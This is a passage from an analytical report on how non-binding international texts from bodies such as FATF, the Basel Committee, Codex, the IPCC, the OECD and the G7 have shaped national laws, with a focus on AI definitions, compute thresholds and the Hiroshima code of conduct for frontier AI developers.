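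However, Ege and his co-authors studied decisions made inside the agencies. A secretariat may change the text of an international plan without changing any national law. Anyone who claims that an AI body has influenced national rules has to show both that the body changed the international text and that the text changed the national rules.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI?

Most of these findings fit the conditions for informal influence that Pollack drew from Kingdon: scarce information, uncertain preferences, a trusted source of expertise and an open policy window. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions more fully than others.

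Information is scarce, which meets half of Moravcsik's requirement, but the other half is unmet because developers, rather than international secretariats, hold most of the missing information. An international body might still gain an advantage by pooling what several governments and companies disclose. The pooled information would help a country without its own testing institute more than it would help the United States or Britain. However, the governments that most need the body's advice usually have no frontier developers in their territory.

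Governments' preferences also seem less settled than they were at Amsterdam. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) found that international texts repeatedly pair AI's enormous opportunities with its serious risks but leave the practical consequences open. A government that believes in both the opportunities and the risks may be open to suggestions about how to balance them. This openness may not last, as ministries, companies and campaigners settle into fixed positions.

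Trust in international bodies varies by country and subject. A government may accept an international body's definition of an AI system and still prefer its own security agencies' advice on whether a model could help someone build a weapon. If a body's members are mostly allies, their rivals may also distrust it.

Natorski counted about 39 speeches that raised AI in the UN General Assembly's general debate in 2023, compared with two mentions in 2017. This growing attention may signal a policy window, but the count doesn't show who caused it. The timing of a proposal can matter even for a body with formal powers, and it probably matters more for an AI body without them. LSE (2021) describes models in which the European Commission sometimes gains by waiting until a like-minded government holds the rotating presidency of the Council.

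Moravcsik's exception may be the most promising comparison. Rules for frontier AI concern ministries of industry, science, justice and defence, and perhaps no single ministry has the knowledge or the incentive to design them all. If so, an international text could give the ministries a common starting point, much as the Commission's plan did for the internal market. The comparison is weaker for business, since large AI companies hardly need an international body's help organising.

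### Who controls the agenda in AI forums?

Natorski argues that governments remain in charge even when companies, academics and campaigners take part, because governments choose the subjects, negotiate the commitments and control their implementation. Japan, Italy and Canada, for instance, put AI on the G7's agenda during their presidencies. South Korea chaired both the expert group and the committee behind the OECD Recommendation on AI, and a government representative told Natorski that the chair had looked for a framework the United States would accept. At the request of the United States, governments at the Council of Europe excluded observers from the most sensitive negotiations on the AI convention.

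These examples fit Moravcsik's view well. If powerful governments decide what an international text may contain, their laws may later match it because it reflects what they already wanted.

One could reply that a government can control the agenda without controlling which options look reasonable. The experts who drafted the OECD's principles narrowed the range of wordings before governments negotiated the final text, so ministers may have chosen freely, but only among the options that were left. Natorski accepts that experts, industry and international organisations might indirectly influence governments, and he notes that UN officials have been very active in setting the UN's AI agenda.

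The reply is plausible, especially for countries that had little part in drafting the text. But it is hard to disprove, because a minister who has absorbed an idea from an international report may believe it was her own. Without observable evidence, the argument could be used to explain any law.

### Five questions to ask about a law

The evidence on AI laws is easier to judge with the same five questions in each case. None of them is decisive alone.

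| Question | Answer that supports influence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did the international text come first? | The text appeared before the government had settled its plans | The government may have written its own plans into the text |
| Does the law copy the text's wording or cite it? | The law cites the text or repeats an unusual phrase | Both may draw on an older document |
| Did lawmakers say they used it? | Drafting papers or debates name the text as a source | Politicians may cite it to defend a choice they had already made |
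| Is there a domestic or company source for the same idea? | A thorough search finds none | The source may be private |
| What happened where the text was absent? | Similar governments without the text chose different rules | Those governments may differ in other ways, or may have read the text anyway |

Matching wording between an international text and a national law is the easiest evidence to find, but it proves little. The international body may have anticipated what governments would do, as the Commission did at Amsterdam, or the text and the law may share a source. If diplomats borrowed from a company's published safety framework for an international code, and legislators later borrowed from it for a law, the code and the law would match even if no legislator had read the code.

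A drafting paper that names the international text as a source is rarer than a law that matches the text, but it is much better evidence of influence because it would seldom exist without that influence. A law can match without influence if the law and the text drew on shared sources. Suppose, using invented figures, that influence initially seems as likely as not. If laws match the text in 90% of cases with influence and 60% of cases without, finding a match raises the probability of influence from 50% to 60%. If drafting papers name the text as a source in 50% of cases with influence and 10% of cases without, finding such a paper raises the probability to 83%.

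The answers may also differ between parts of the same law. For example, a parliament might take its definition of AI from the OECD but its reporting duty from a company's policy.

Looking at places where an international text was absent comes closest to testing what would have happened without it. This comparison is also the hardest to make for frontier AI, because few governments have frontier developers in their territory and most of those governments helped write the main international texts. Where no good comparison exists, the argument has to rest mostly on the dates and drafting records.

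## How have non-binding recommendations become national law in other fields?

AI laws offer few good comparisons, but finance, food safety, climate policy and education have a longer record. International bodies in these fields have been issuing non-binding texts for decades, and national laws have sometimes followed, for different reasons. The evidence that the texts led to the laws is much stronger in some fields than in others.

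### Peer review with a public list

G7 leaders created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit in July 1989 (FATF, 2019). They founded it by declaration rather than treaty, to work out how to stop criminals from laundering drug money through banks. Eight more countries joined to add expertise and other points of view, according to FATF's first report. The task force now has 40 members, and most other countries have promised to follow its standards by joining one of nine regional bodies.

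FATF's Recommendations, which are not legally binding, set out what countries' laws should contain, such as a requirement that banks verify who their customers are. After the September 2001 attacks, FATF also recommended that every country make financing terrorism a crime.

FATF first assesses compliance through a mutual evaluation, its name for peer review. Experts from other countries visit a country, grade its laws against each Recommendation and judge how well the laws work in practice. FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* describes the next steps under the criteria used before a revision in October 2024. A country entered a closer review if it had failing grades on 20 or more Recommendations or low effectiveness in at least six of eleven areas. It then had a year to improve. If it made too little progress, FATF drew up an action plan with the government and could put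 the country on a public list.

Most listed countries are on the grey list, meaning they have promised to carry out their plans. The black list is for the most serious cases, and in October 2026 it contained only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to the National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). To leave the grey list, a country must complete nearly all of its plan and pass an inspection. By October 2024, FATF had publicly named 112 jurisdictions and removed 85 of them after reforms, according to *"Black and grey" lists* by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence service.

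FATF can't fine a country or freeze its money, but banks penalize the countries it lists, as the political scientist Julia Morse explained in a talk on her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*. National regulators require banks to look harder at risky customers, and in 2021 they fined banks close to $2 billion for failures of this kind. Nobody agrees on what makes a country risky, but the grey list gives banks a public, precise classification that is easy to put into a risk model.

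Payments to and from a listed country then go through more checks, so they take longer and cost more. Some foreign banks stop dealing with the country's banks. Local banks, which would normally resist new regulation, start asking their government for it. In the Philippines, companies that handle the money workers abroad send home pressed for new laws because delays and higher fees threatened their business.

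Morse compared how quickly listed and unlisted countries adopted strong laws against terrorist financing. About 20 countries had such laws in 2009, just before FATF began its current listing system, and more than 100 had them about six years later. None of the countries FATF went on to list had a strong law in 2009, but almost all had one within five years of being listed. An unlisted country had only about a 25% chance of adopting one over a similar period. Morse puts the difference at eight to one. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, moved more slowly than some poorer countries that it did list.

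This is strong evidence by the standards of research on soft law, because the text came before the laws, each listing named the missing law, and there was a comparison group. The timing also suggests that the listings mattered. FATF had recommended these laws since 2001, when governments were unusually keen to act, but eight years of recommendation and peer review had produced only about 20 strong ones before the new list, and the rapid change came after it.

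The comparison has limits because FATF listed the countries with the weakest laws, which also had the most room to improve and may have been under pressure from the United States or receiving technical help. A strong law may also change little in practice. Countries that adopt one tend to suffer fewer terrorist attacks afterwards, but Morse accepts that this doesn't show the law was the cause.

### Does a listing really cost money?

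Morse's explanation depends on banks punishing listed countries, and researchers disagree about how much banks do this. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) found that international banks moved resources away from listed states. Two later studies, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) and *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), used machine learning to choose among the many other factors that might affect capital flows, such as American interest rates.

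| Study | Data | Estimated effect of grey-listing |
|---|---|---|
| Morse | 39 countries, 10 of them listed, 2010–2015 | Bank inflows fall by about 15–16% |
| Kida and Paetzold | 89 mostly emerging and developing countries, 2000–2017 | Capital inflows fall by 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Banking transactions, capital flows and currency trading | Inflows fall by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP and recover only 40–70% of the loss after delisting |

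The newest estimate is at most about a third of the one from 2021. Morse's figure is also fragile. Her model left out most of the available observations because data on controls such as inflation and debt were missing. When the controls are dropped and those observations restored, the estimated fall shrinks to less than 3% and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) concluded in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* that their results cast doubt on the idea that markets do the enforcing.

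Payment records suggest that listing has a modest effect. Kida and Paetzold report that listed countries receive 7–10% fewer payments through Swift, the messaging network that connects banks, but don't consistently send fewer. Lagarda and Verastegui also found that inflows drop abruptly at the date of listing, which is hard to explain by a country's longer-term problems. Listing probably does some financial harm, mainly to emerging economies that depend on foreign banks, though early estimates seem to have overstated it.

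The economic harm a government expects from greylisting may affect its laws more than the harm it suffers. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) describes how businesses and civil society groups have cited the threat of economic damage to press governments for reform, and how governments have cited it to weaken opposition to laws they wanted to pass. In the second case, FATF didn't change what the government wanted, but it still had influence if the law would otherwise have failed or passed later.

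### Is a grey list influence or coercion?

A critic could say that none of this shows the influence of a recommendation, because a finance minister who changes the law for fear that foreign banks might abandon the country has been threatened rather than persuaded. This objection is strongest for states with no seat. A guide to the process from Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (FIA (2025)) explains that the 40 members make every listing decision by consensus. Most of the countries subject to those decisions therefore have no part in making them.

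FATF's history supports the criticism that its standards spread through coercion. From 2000 it ran an earlier blacklist aimed at jurisdictions outside its membership, which it largely suspended after criticism from the IMF and the World Bank. Morse also describes the early spread of the standards as coercive, because FATF expected countries to comply whether or not they had helped write them. A small state with little financial crime, such as Fiji, might reasonably ask why it needs the same laws as Switzerland. For a time, no international bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru.

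Defenders of the lists can correctly point out that a grey listing doesn't oblige an American bank to apply stricter checks to every customer from the country, since a bank's legal duties come from American law. But the banks' reaction is hard to treat as an accident, since FATF itself says that public warnings "put pressure on the identified jurisdictions" to fix their problems and keep their place in the global economy.

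A better reply is that members face the pressure too. The list included Greece in its early days, and FATF threatened to suspend Turkey, another member, for moving too slowly on terrorist financing. Both governments had agreed to the standards and to judging one another by them. The list probably wouldn't have the same effect on the United States, though, because much of the pressure comes from banks that American regulators supervise.

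FATF has also tried to make the process fairer. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025), a Swiss anti-corruption organisation, accepts that poor countries are over-represented on the grey list, more than half of which was then in sub-Saharan Africa. But it points to the 2024 criteria, which take more account of the risk a country poses to others, and to the listing of Bulgaria, Croatia and Monaco. Kenya, Nigeria and Jamaica have attended meetings as guests (FATF (2025)), and the chairs of the regional bodies now sit on a group that advises on strategy (FATF (2026)). These changes give outsiders more of a voice, but the 40 members still make the decisions.

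The critic is therefore right about many countries without a seat at FATF, for which the word "recommendation" is misleading. This coercion still counts as influence without formal authority, but it limits what the case can prove. FATF's non-binding text can achieve a lot when ignoring it is expensive, but FATF's record before 2010 suggests that the text achieved much less on its own.

Even recommendations backed by pressure seem better at producing laws than results. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports that 84% of the outcomes evaluators assessed in the world's least developed countries had low effectiveness. A government under pressure can pass a law within months, but training the investigators and judges needed to apply it may take years.

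### Regulators who write the text themselves

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets standards for how much capital banks should hold against losses. Capital is the money from shareholders and past profits that a bank can lose and still repay its depositors. Like FATF, the Committee has no formal supranational authority, and BIS's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) states that its decisions have no legal force. But its members are the central banks and supervisors that regulate banks in their own countries. After they negotiate a standard, many of them can turn it into regulation at home, or at least draft the law that will.

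This gives the people who apply the text a stake in it. It also gives each supervisor some assurance that the others will be strict too, so its own banks won't lose business to foreign rivals.

The latest standards, the final part of Basel III, were due to take effect from January 2023. Banks that use their own models to estimate risk tend to find that they need less capital, and one of the standards, the output floor, limits this reduction. Suppose a bank has risk-adjusted assets of €100 billion under the standard formula and €60 billion under its own model. The floor is 72.5% of the standard figure, so the bank has to hold capital against €72.5 billion.

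The Basel Committee publishes a table of which members have put each standard into force, and teams of reviewers compare national rules with the text. By the end of September 2025, the output floor was in effect in around 80% of member jurisdictions, but the new rules on market risk, meaning losses from trading, were in effect in fewer than 40%. *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall* reports that only about a third of members had fully implemented every revised standard by that date.

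The Committee has clearly influenced the content of national rules, since dozens of countries are unlikely to have arrived independently at a floor of 72.5%. Its influence on how strict those rules are is less certain, because supervisors had just lived through the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and might have raised capital requirements without any committee. The monitoring can't settle this because it measures whether national rules match the Committee's text, not why they match. Adoption by many countries outside the Committee is stronger evidence of its influence, because their supervisors didn't help draft the text, though some of them may have been trying to reassure foreign investors.

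The United States is a test of what happens when a national government no longer wants what its regulators agreed to. In 2023, American regulators proposed rules that would have raised capital requirements by up to 20%. Banks lobbied hard against them. In March 2026 the regulators withdrew that draft and issued new proposals, as the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) explains. These would lower requirements for large Wall Street banks by about 5%, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected to finish the rules by the end of the year.

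The Basel text was the same in 2023 and 2026, so it can't explain why the American plan changed from a large increase to a small cut. *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that the 2026 proposal also rejects the output floor, which leaves the EU with difficult decisions about its own. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reports that the proposal didn't include a deadline for banks to comply.

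Wilkes (2026), in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*, reported that the Commission would start work on permanent changes to the market-risk rules so that European banks could compete on level terms with American ones. The same concern for level competition that helped supervisors tighten their rules together now encourages them to loosen those rules jointly.

The Committee has few ways to pressure a member that departs from the text. In 2014 its reviewers graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, and no penalty followed. Banks have reason to avoid a country on a money-laundering list, but little or none to avoid one whose banks hold slightly less capital than Basel recommends. The Committee expects to publish its next assessments of the United States and the EU in 2027 and 2029, by which time the new rules may be well established.

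### A recommendation that a treaty refers to

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies set up in the early 1960s, recommends food standards, such as the maximum amount of a pesticide that should remain on an apple. For three decades governments could adopt or ignore them. Then, in January 1995, the World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures took effect. This treaty covers rules that protect human, animal and plant health and names Codex as the source of international standards on food safety.

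The WTO's Sanitary and Phytosanitary Agreement gave Codex standards legal consequences without making them compulsory or changing the work Codex does. A national rule that conforms to a Codex standard is presumed to be consistent with the agreement. A country may adopt a stricter rule if it has a scientific justification. If it doesn't, another WTO member can bring a case and may eventually win the right to impose trade penalties.

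The long dispute over beef hormones shows how much influence non-binding standards can have. The European Community had banned meat from cattle treated with certain growth hormones, and the United States and Canada wanted to sell it there. In July 1995 Codex adopted standards that treated several of these hormones as safe when farmers used them properly. The vote was 33 to 29 with seven abstentions, which was unusually close for a technical body. Governments had noticed that a Codex vote could now help decide a trade dispute.

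The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the Europeans in 1998, but on narrower grounds than the Americans wanted. It held that the agreement had not turned Codex standards into binding rules, and that a government could aim for a higher level of protection. The European ban failed because it was not based on a proper risk assessment. The WTO then allowed the United States to impose penalties worth about $117 million a year. The EU accepted the penalties, commissioned more scientific work and kept the ban. In 2009 a deal between the two sides gave untreated beef better access to the European market.

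This is good evidence about the mechanism, because both sides publicly argued over the Codex text and the WTO set a penalty for departing from it. It is much weaker evidence about national food law in general, because disputes are rare and involve governments that can afford years of litigation. Some countries with small food agencies apply Codex limits where they have none of their own, but they might do so to save work even if the WTO agreement didn't exist.

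The treaty also works mainly against stricter rules. An exporter can challenge a food rule for being stricter than Codex without good reason, but nobody can use the treaty to make a careless government raise its standards. This is because the treaty was written to keep trade open, and the legal force a treaty gives to outside recommendations serves that treaty's purposes.

### Scientific assessment

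The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies created in 1988, tries to influence governments by telling them what is known about climate change. Scientists review published research and write reports that are supposed to inform policy without recommending any particular one. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This is slow and sometimes frustrates the scientists, but it makes the summary awkward for a government to dismiss later.

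The clearest case of an effect on law is Britain's net zero target. *Global Warming of 1.5°C*, a report published in October 2018, found that keeping warming to that level would require global carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero around 2050, with people removing as much from the air as they emitted. A week later, the British, Scottish and Welsh governments asked their official climate advisers whether the report meant Britain's target should change. In May 2019 the advisers recommended net zero by 2050, and in June Parliament wrote it into law, replacing a target of an 80% cut.

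New Zealand's law of the same year shows the IPCC's influence even more clearly. It required methane emissions from farming and waste to fall by between 24% and 47% by 2050. The government took this unusual range from the IPCC's report, where it described the middle half of the scenarios that kept warming to about 1.5°C. The figures were global, and the IPCC had not proposed them as a target for any country. In October 2025, a later government announced that it would lower the range to 14–24%.

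These documents show that the report influenced the numbers and probably the timing. It is less clear whether the report caused the decision to legislate. Britain had passed its main climate law in 2008, both countries had joined the Paris Agreement, and large protests were under way in London while the advisers were finishing their work. In 2017, before the report existed, Sweden's parliament had adopted a net-zero target for 2045. Governments had also asked for the report as part of the Paris negotiations, so some of them may have been looking for a reason to do more.

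Statistical studies have trouble isolating the IPCC's effect because every government receives the same report on the same day, leaving no unexposed group for comparison. Fankhauser, Gennaioli and Collins (2016), in *Do International Factors Influence the Passage of Climate Change Legislation?*, examined laws in 66 jurisdictions up to 2013. They found that countries were considerably more likely to legislate when others had already done so, and that countries passed more laws after hosting a climate summit. They didn't measure the effect of scientific reports, so their data can't show whether an IPCC assessment prompted the first countries to legislate.

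Countries with access to the same IPCC reports have passed very different laws. The United States took part in the IPCC's work for decades without passing a national law limiting its total greenhouse gas emissions. Scientific assessments seem to give willing governments better targets and a stronger case for action, but an unwilling government can accept the science and do little about it.

### Comparison without a penalty

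The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science and publishes the results by country. Countries face no penalty for a bad score, so any pressure on them has to come from domestic embarrassment.

The first results, published in December 2001, embarrassed Germany. Many Germans had thought their schools were among the best in the world, but the country scored 484 in reading, below the OECD average of 500. Its results also depended unusually strongly on pupils' family backgrounds. The education ministers of the German states agreed on areas for reform within days and adopted common national standards for schools in 2003 and 2004. The federal government put €4 billion into all-day schooling. Reformers had wanted some of these changes for years, but the results gave them an opening, much like the policy windows Kingdon described.

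The United States had middling PISA results and hardly reacted. In *When Do Numbers Count?* (2013), Martens and Niemann compared Germany and the United States and argued that PISA mattered in Germany because the scores contradicted what people believed about their schools. A two-country comparison can't rule out every other explanation, but it shows that the same ranking can transform the debate in one country and barely affect it in another.

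Timing alone is weak evidence that the OECD influenced a law. Congress passed No Child Left Behind, a major law on school testing, two weeks after the first PISA results came out, but the bill had been before Congress since the spring and came from an American debate about school standards. Germany's reforms had mixed results. Its scores rose for about a decade and then fell, and by 2022 its reading score was 480.

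The EU tried to use comparison more systematically through the open method of coordination, launched by its leaders in Lisbon in 2000. Without binding law, governments agreed on common goals in areas such as employment, measured their progress with shared indicators and reviewed one another's policies. They aimed for 70% of working-age people to have jobs by 2010 but reached only about 64%, partly because of a severe recession. A 2004 review for the EU, led by the former Dutch prime minister Wim Kok, had already concluded that the method was falling far short of expectations because governments weren't taking the comparisons seriously. Few voters knew about the indicators, so a government could miss a target with little public criticism.

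### Which routes work best?

Of these devices, a penalty for ignoring the text has the strongest record. FATF's list is the only one that brought rapid change to many countries that had previously shown little interest, and the comparison with unlisted countries makes coincidence unlikely. The penalty doesn't have to come from the body that wrote the text, and it may not have to be large, but someone outside the government has to be willing to impose it and the country has to be vulnerable to it.

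Ownership by regulators comes next. The Basel Committee has got detailed and sometimes very technical rules into the law of most of its members, which a published list of countries with weak rules could not do. But ownership lasts only as long as the politicians whom regulators answer to agree with them. It may work best where the public pays little attention and the affected companies are not fighting the rules, and banks accept capital requirements without a fight only some of the time.

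The legal hook ranks third, mostly because its effects are slow and harder to measure. It works like a penalty that applies only if another government brings a case and wins. It is probably more durable than ownership, since a change of government doesn't cancel a treaty, but it requires states to have already agreed to a binding treaty.

Assessment and comparison have none of these supports, and they are less effective than the others at changing a reluctant government's law. They can still matter earlier, when a government is deciding which problems to address and what target would be reasonable. The British and German examples both began with governments, or at least reformers close to power, who could use what the international body had published.

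None of the routes has worked reliably on the largest economies. The EU accepted trade penalties to keep its ban on hormone-treated beef, and the United States is about to adopt bank rules without the output floor its own regulators helped negotiate. Most of FATF's successes came in countries that needed access to foreign banks. A body that wanted similar results in frontier AI would have to influence the United States and China, which are home to the leading developers and have the least to fear from being left out.

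## Have OECD and G7 texts changed national AI laws?

The OECD's definition of an AI system and the G7's code of conduct for developers have the best claim to have influenced AI laws. Countries that ignore them face no penalty like those banks impose on countries on FATF's grey list. The definition has still entered law in Europe, the United States and Asia, but few laws show the code's influence.

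### The definition of an AI system

In its 2019 Recommendation, the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". By 2023 this definition looked dated because a chatbot writes text, which isn't obviously a prediction or a decision, and nobody programs all of its objectives into it directly.

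The OECD adopted a new version of its definition of an AI system on 8 November 2023 and explained each change online. A system's objectives could now be "explicit or implicit", because a model such as ChatGPT acquires some of them from the text it imitates and from human feedback. The system "infers" how to generate its outputs, which now include "content". The OECD also changed "real" environments to "physical" ones, partly because virtual environments are real too.

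Four details help to trace the wording from one text to the next.

| Text | Objectives | How outputs arise | "Content" listed? | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, May 2019 | Human-defined | System makes them | No | Real or virtual |
| US National AI Initiative Act, January 2021 | Human-defined | System makes them | No | Real or virtual |
| European Commission proposal, April 2021 | Human-defined | System generates them | Yes | Those the system interacts with |
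| Council of the EU draft, December 2022 | A given set | System infers how to achieve its objectives | Yes | Those the system interacts with |
| European Parliament draft, June 2023 | Explicit or implicit | System generates them | No | Physical or virtual |
| OECD, November 2023 | Explicit or implicit | System infers how to generate them | Yes | Physical or virtual |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | System infers how to generate them | Yes | Physical or virtual |
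| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | System infers how to generate them | Yes | Physical or virtual |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Explicit or implicit | System infers how to generate them | No outputs listed | Physical or virtual |

The OECD published its definition of AI first, in 2019, but much of its 2023 wording had already appeared in EU drafts. In 2021 the Commission listed content among the outputs of AI systems. The Council's draft already contained "infers", according to Wilson Sonsini's summary, *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022). Akin Gump's *EU negotiators agreed on a definition of AI* (2023) reports that Parliament's negotiators settled on "explicit or implicit objectives" in March 2023, eight months before the OECD adopted the phrase. These phrases may still have originated at the OECD, since the Commission takes part in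 its work and could have heard them there. But the OECD did want its revision to bring its definition closer to the rules being developed in the EU and Japan.

The EU then moved towards the OECD's definition. In its June amendments, the European Parliament had already called for a definition "closely aligned with the work of international organisations". After the OECD's revision, Karathanasis (2023) found that Parliament's text still lacked four of the OECD's words: "infer", "input", "content" and "adaptiveness". The final Act includes all four ideas, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page shows. The Council of the EU wrote in its press release on the December deal, *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), that the compromise "aligns the definition with the approach proposed by the OECD".

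Aligning the EU AI Act's definition of AI with the OECD's may also have changed what it covers. The Commission's version relied on a list of programming techniques, and the Council's was limited to machine learning and approaches based on logic and knowledge. Parliament wanted no such limit. The OECD's text, which names no technique, probably offered the two sides a neutral compromise. The Act mentions the techniques only in its explanatory preamble, in *Recital 12*.

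The Council of Europe's drafters copied the OECD more directly. In the treaty's explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) says the definition of an AI system "is drawn from the latest revised definition adopted by the OECD". The drafters chose it for its quality and because shared terms would help governments apply different AI texts consistently. They also drew on the OECD for examples of the stages in an AI system's life, from planning to retirement.

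### How the OECD's words reached California

California has an unusually full record of how its bills define artificial intelligence. By April 2024, legislators had introduced 63 bills and resolutions that session that mentioned AI, many with their own definition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2885* (2024), an analysis of a bill to create a single definition, reproduces the definitions in twelve other bills. Eight contain the phrase "human-defined objectives" from the OECD's 2019 definition, two contain "explicit or implicit objectives" from the 2023 version, and only two resemble neither version.

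The committee's analyst wrote that AB 2885 took its definition from the OECD, "with minor changes", and called the choice justified. One change was to write "engineered or machine-based" instead of "machine-based". The analyst traced this wording to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had adapted its own definition from the OECD's 2019 definition.

AB 2885 became law in 2024. A year later, SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, defined an AI model in almost exactly the same words, including "engineered or" (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025). The drafters of SB 53 could have copied the definition from AB 2885 without consulting any OECD document, which would still count as OECD influence, though indirect.

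On nearly all of the five questions, the evidence from California supports the claim that the OECD influenced the state's definition of AI. The OECD text came first, California's wording matches it, and an official paper cites the OECD as the source. Bills that did not use the OECD definition give some idea of what legislators might have written instead. One defined AI as "the simulation of human intelligence processes by computer systems or other machines". Without the OECD text, legislators would still have defined AI, but probably differently.

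The US Congress copied the 2019 OECD definition almost word for word into the National AI Initiative Act, but this is weaker evidence of OECD influence. American officials had helped negotiate the OECD text, so Congress was partly borrowing from its own government. President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on the same definition, which explains the similarity between the order and the OECD text noted in gdpr.blog.hu's *OECD new definition of artificial intelligence systems* (2023). South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also refers to a system that infers predictions, recommendations and decisions affecting real and virtual environments. That match suggests OECD influence, though it doesn't show which text the drafters used.

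Not all governments have adopted the OECD's definition. *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI rules by the law firm White & Case, notes that the EU's definition is not identical to the OECD's, that definitions differ among American states, and that China and Israel have no comprehensive definition. Even so, few other provisions of AI law have such a well-documented international source.

### Who chose the compute thresholds?

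The definition has little effect on which companies a frontier law covers, because all of the definitions above include many spam filters as well as every frontier model. To single out frontier developers, lawmakers have mostly relied on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model.

By a common estimate, training a model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token of training data (a word or part of one). A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data would therefore need about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU would presume that this model poses systemic risk, because its threshold for general-purpose models is 10²⁵ operations. The model would not count as a frontier model under California's SB 53, which sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

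Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 set the American threshold at 10²⁶ operations and told companies to report to the government on models trained with more than that. Outsiders estimated that training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the order was aimed mainly at the next generation. That summer, researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies had argued for using compute as a first filter.

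California legislators adopted the executive order's numerical threshold in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, and kept it in SB 53 after President Trump had revoked the order. The pressure to pass SB 53 was also domestic. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, three American advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and the developer Anthropic supported it.

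The EU arrived at its compute threshold differently. In June 2023, Parliament defined "large training runs" as those needing computing resources "above a very high threshold", and the Council's press release on the December deal described "high impact" models as ones with capabilities well above average. Neither gave a figure. The final Act set the threshold at 10²⁵, which the Commission said at the time would capture GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Unlike the American order, the EU's rule was meant to cover models already in use. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it.

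Neither the OECD nor the G7 had proposed a threshold that these lawmakers could have copied. The G7 code refers only to "the most advanced AI systems". The OECD did not ask the public about risk thresholds for advanced AI until the summer of 2024, when both numbers were already public. The claim of influence therefore fails the first of the five questions. South Korea's government later chose 10²⁶ for its own rules, so thresholds may spread between countries without an international body.

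One phrase that affects SB 53's scope does seem to have come from abroad. The law covers only "foundation models", which must be designed for generality of output and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The European Parliament's 2023 amendments contain almost the same words. Stanford researchers coined "foundation model" in 2021, so California need not have taken that term from Europe, but "distinctive tasks" is unusual enough to suggest that someone in California had read the European draft. If so, California borrowed the wording from a foreign legislature rather than from the OECD or the G7.

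International bodies such as the OECD supplied much of the vocabulary for frontier AI rules, while domestic and EU lawmakers decided who had to comply. A shared vocabulary helps companies compare their duties in different countries and could simplify a later agreement. But SB 53 would cover the same developers if California had chosen another reasonable definition of AI, whereas a threshold ten times lower could bring in many more.

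### Did the OECD's principles spread as well?

The OECD Recommendation also contains principles, for example that AI should be transparent and that the people who run it should be accountable. White & Case counted 49 adherents by April 2026. The G20, whose members include China, based its own AI principles on the OECD's in 2019.

A principle is much harder to trace than a definition, because a law can match a principle without being based on it. The ethicists Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 sets of AI guidelines in 2019 and found that 73 mentioned transparency and 68 mentioned justice or fairness. Most of these guidelines were older than the OECD's principles. A government that requires transparency today may have got the idea from any of these guidelines, or from its existing consumer law.

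The OECD reviewed the spread of its AI principles in 2023, mainly by collecting the AI policies that governments had reported to its database and sorting them by the principle each seemed to serve. By then, more than 50 countries had national AI strategies, and the database held over 900 policies. These counts are a useful measure of government activity, but they include policies even if the officials who wrote them never thought about the OECD.

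Golpayegani and colleagues studied similarities among international texts. A legal researcher coded six of the thirteen documents by hand, and the team used software to find recurring topics in all of them. More than half of the documents came from EU bodies. The method can identify themes that international bodies share, but it can't show whether those themes spread to national laws, because the sample doesn't include those laws.

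White & Case says that principles from the OECD, the UN and the G7 should in theory make members' rules more consistent, but "in practice this does not seem to have worked". This may be slightly too harsh, because the principles could have influenced governments that then wrote different laws. But the evidence for that influence is much weaker than the evidence for the definition's influence.

### The Hiroshima code of conduct

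The G7 code is closer in content to frontier AI regulation. Japan started the Hiroshima process during its G7 presidency in May 2023, and G7 leaders published the code on 30 October, the same day as Biden's executive order. Under the code, developers of advanced AI should take eleven kinds of action, including testing models before and after release for risks such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, publishing the models' capabilities and limits, protecting them from theft, and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

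Much of the G7 code had an American source. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House on outside testing, security, public reporting and labelling AI content. Most of these commitments have a close counterpart in the code. A later American law could therefore resemble the code because both drew on the White House commitments.

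The code had no monitoring at first. The OECD tested a reporting framework in 2024 and opened it to companies in February 2025. A company that takes part answers questions in seven areas:

- how it identifies and evaluates risks
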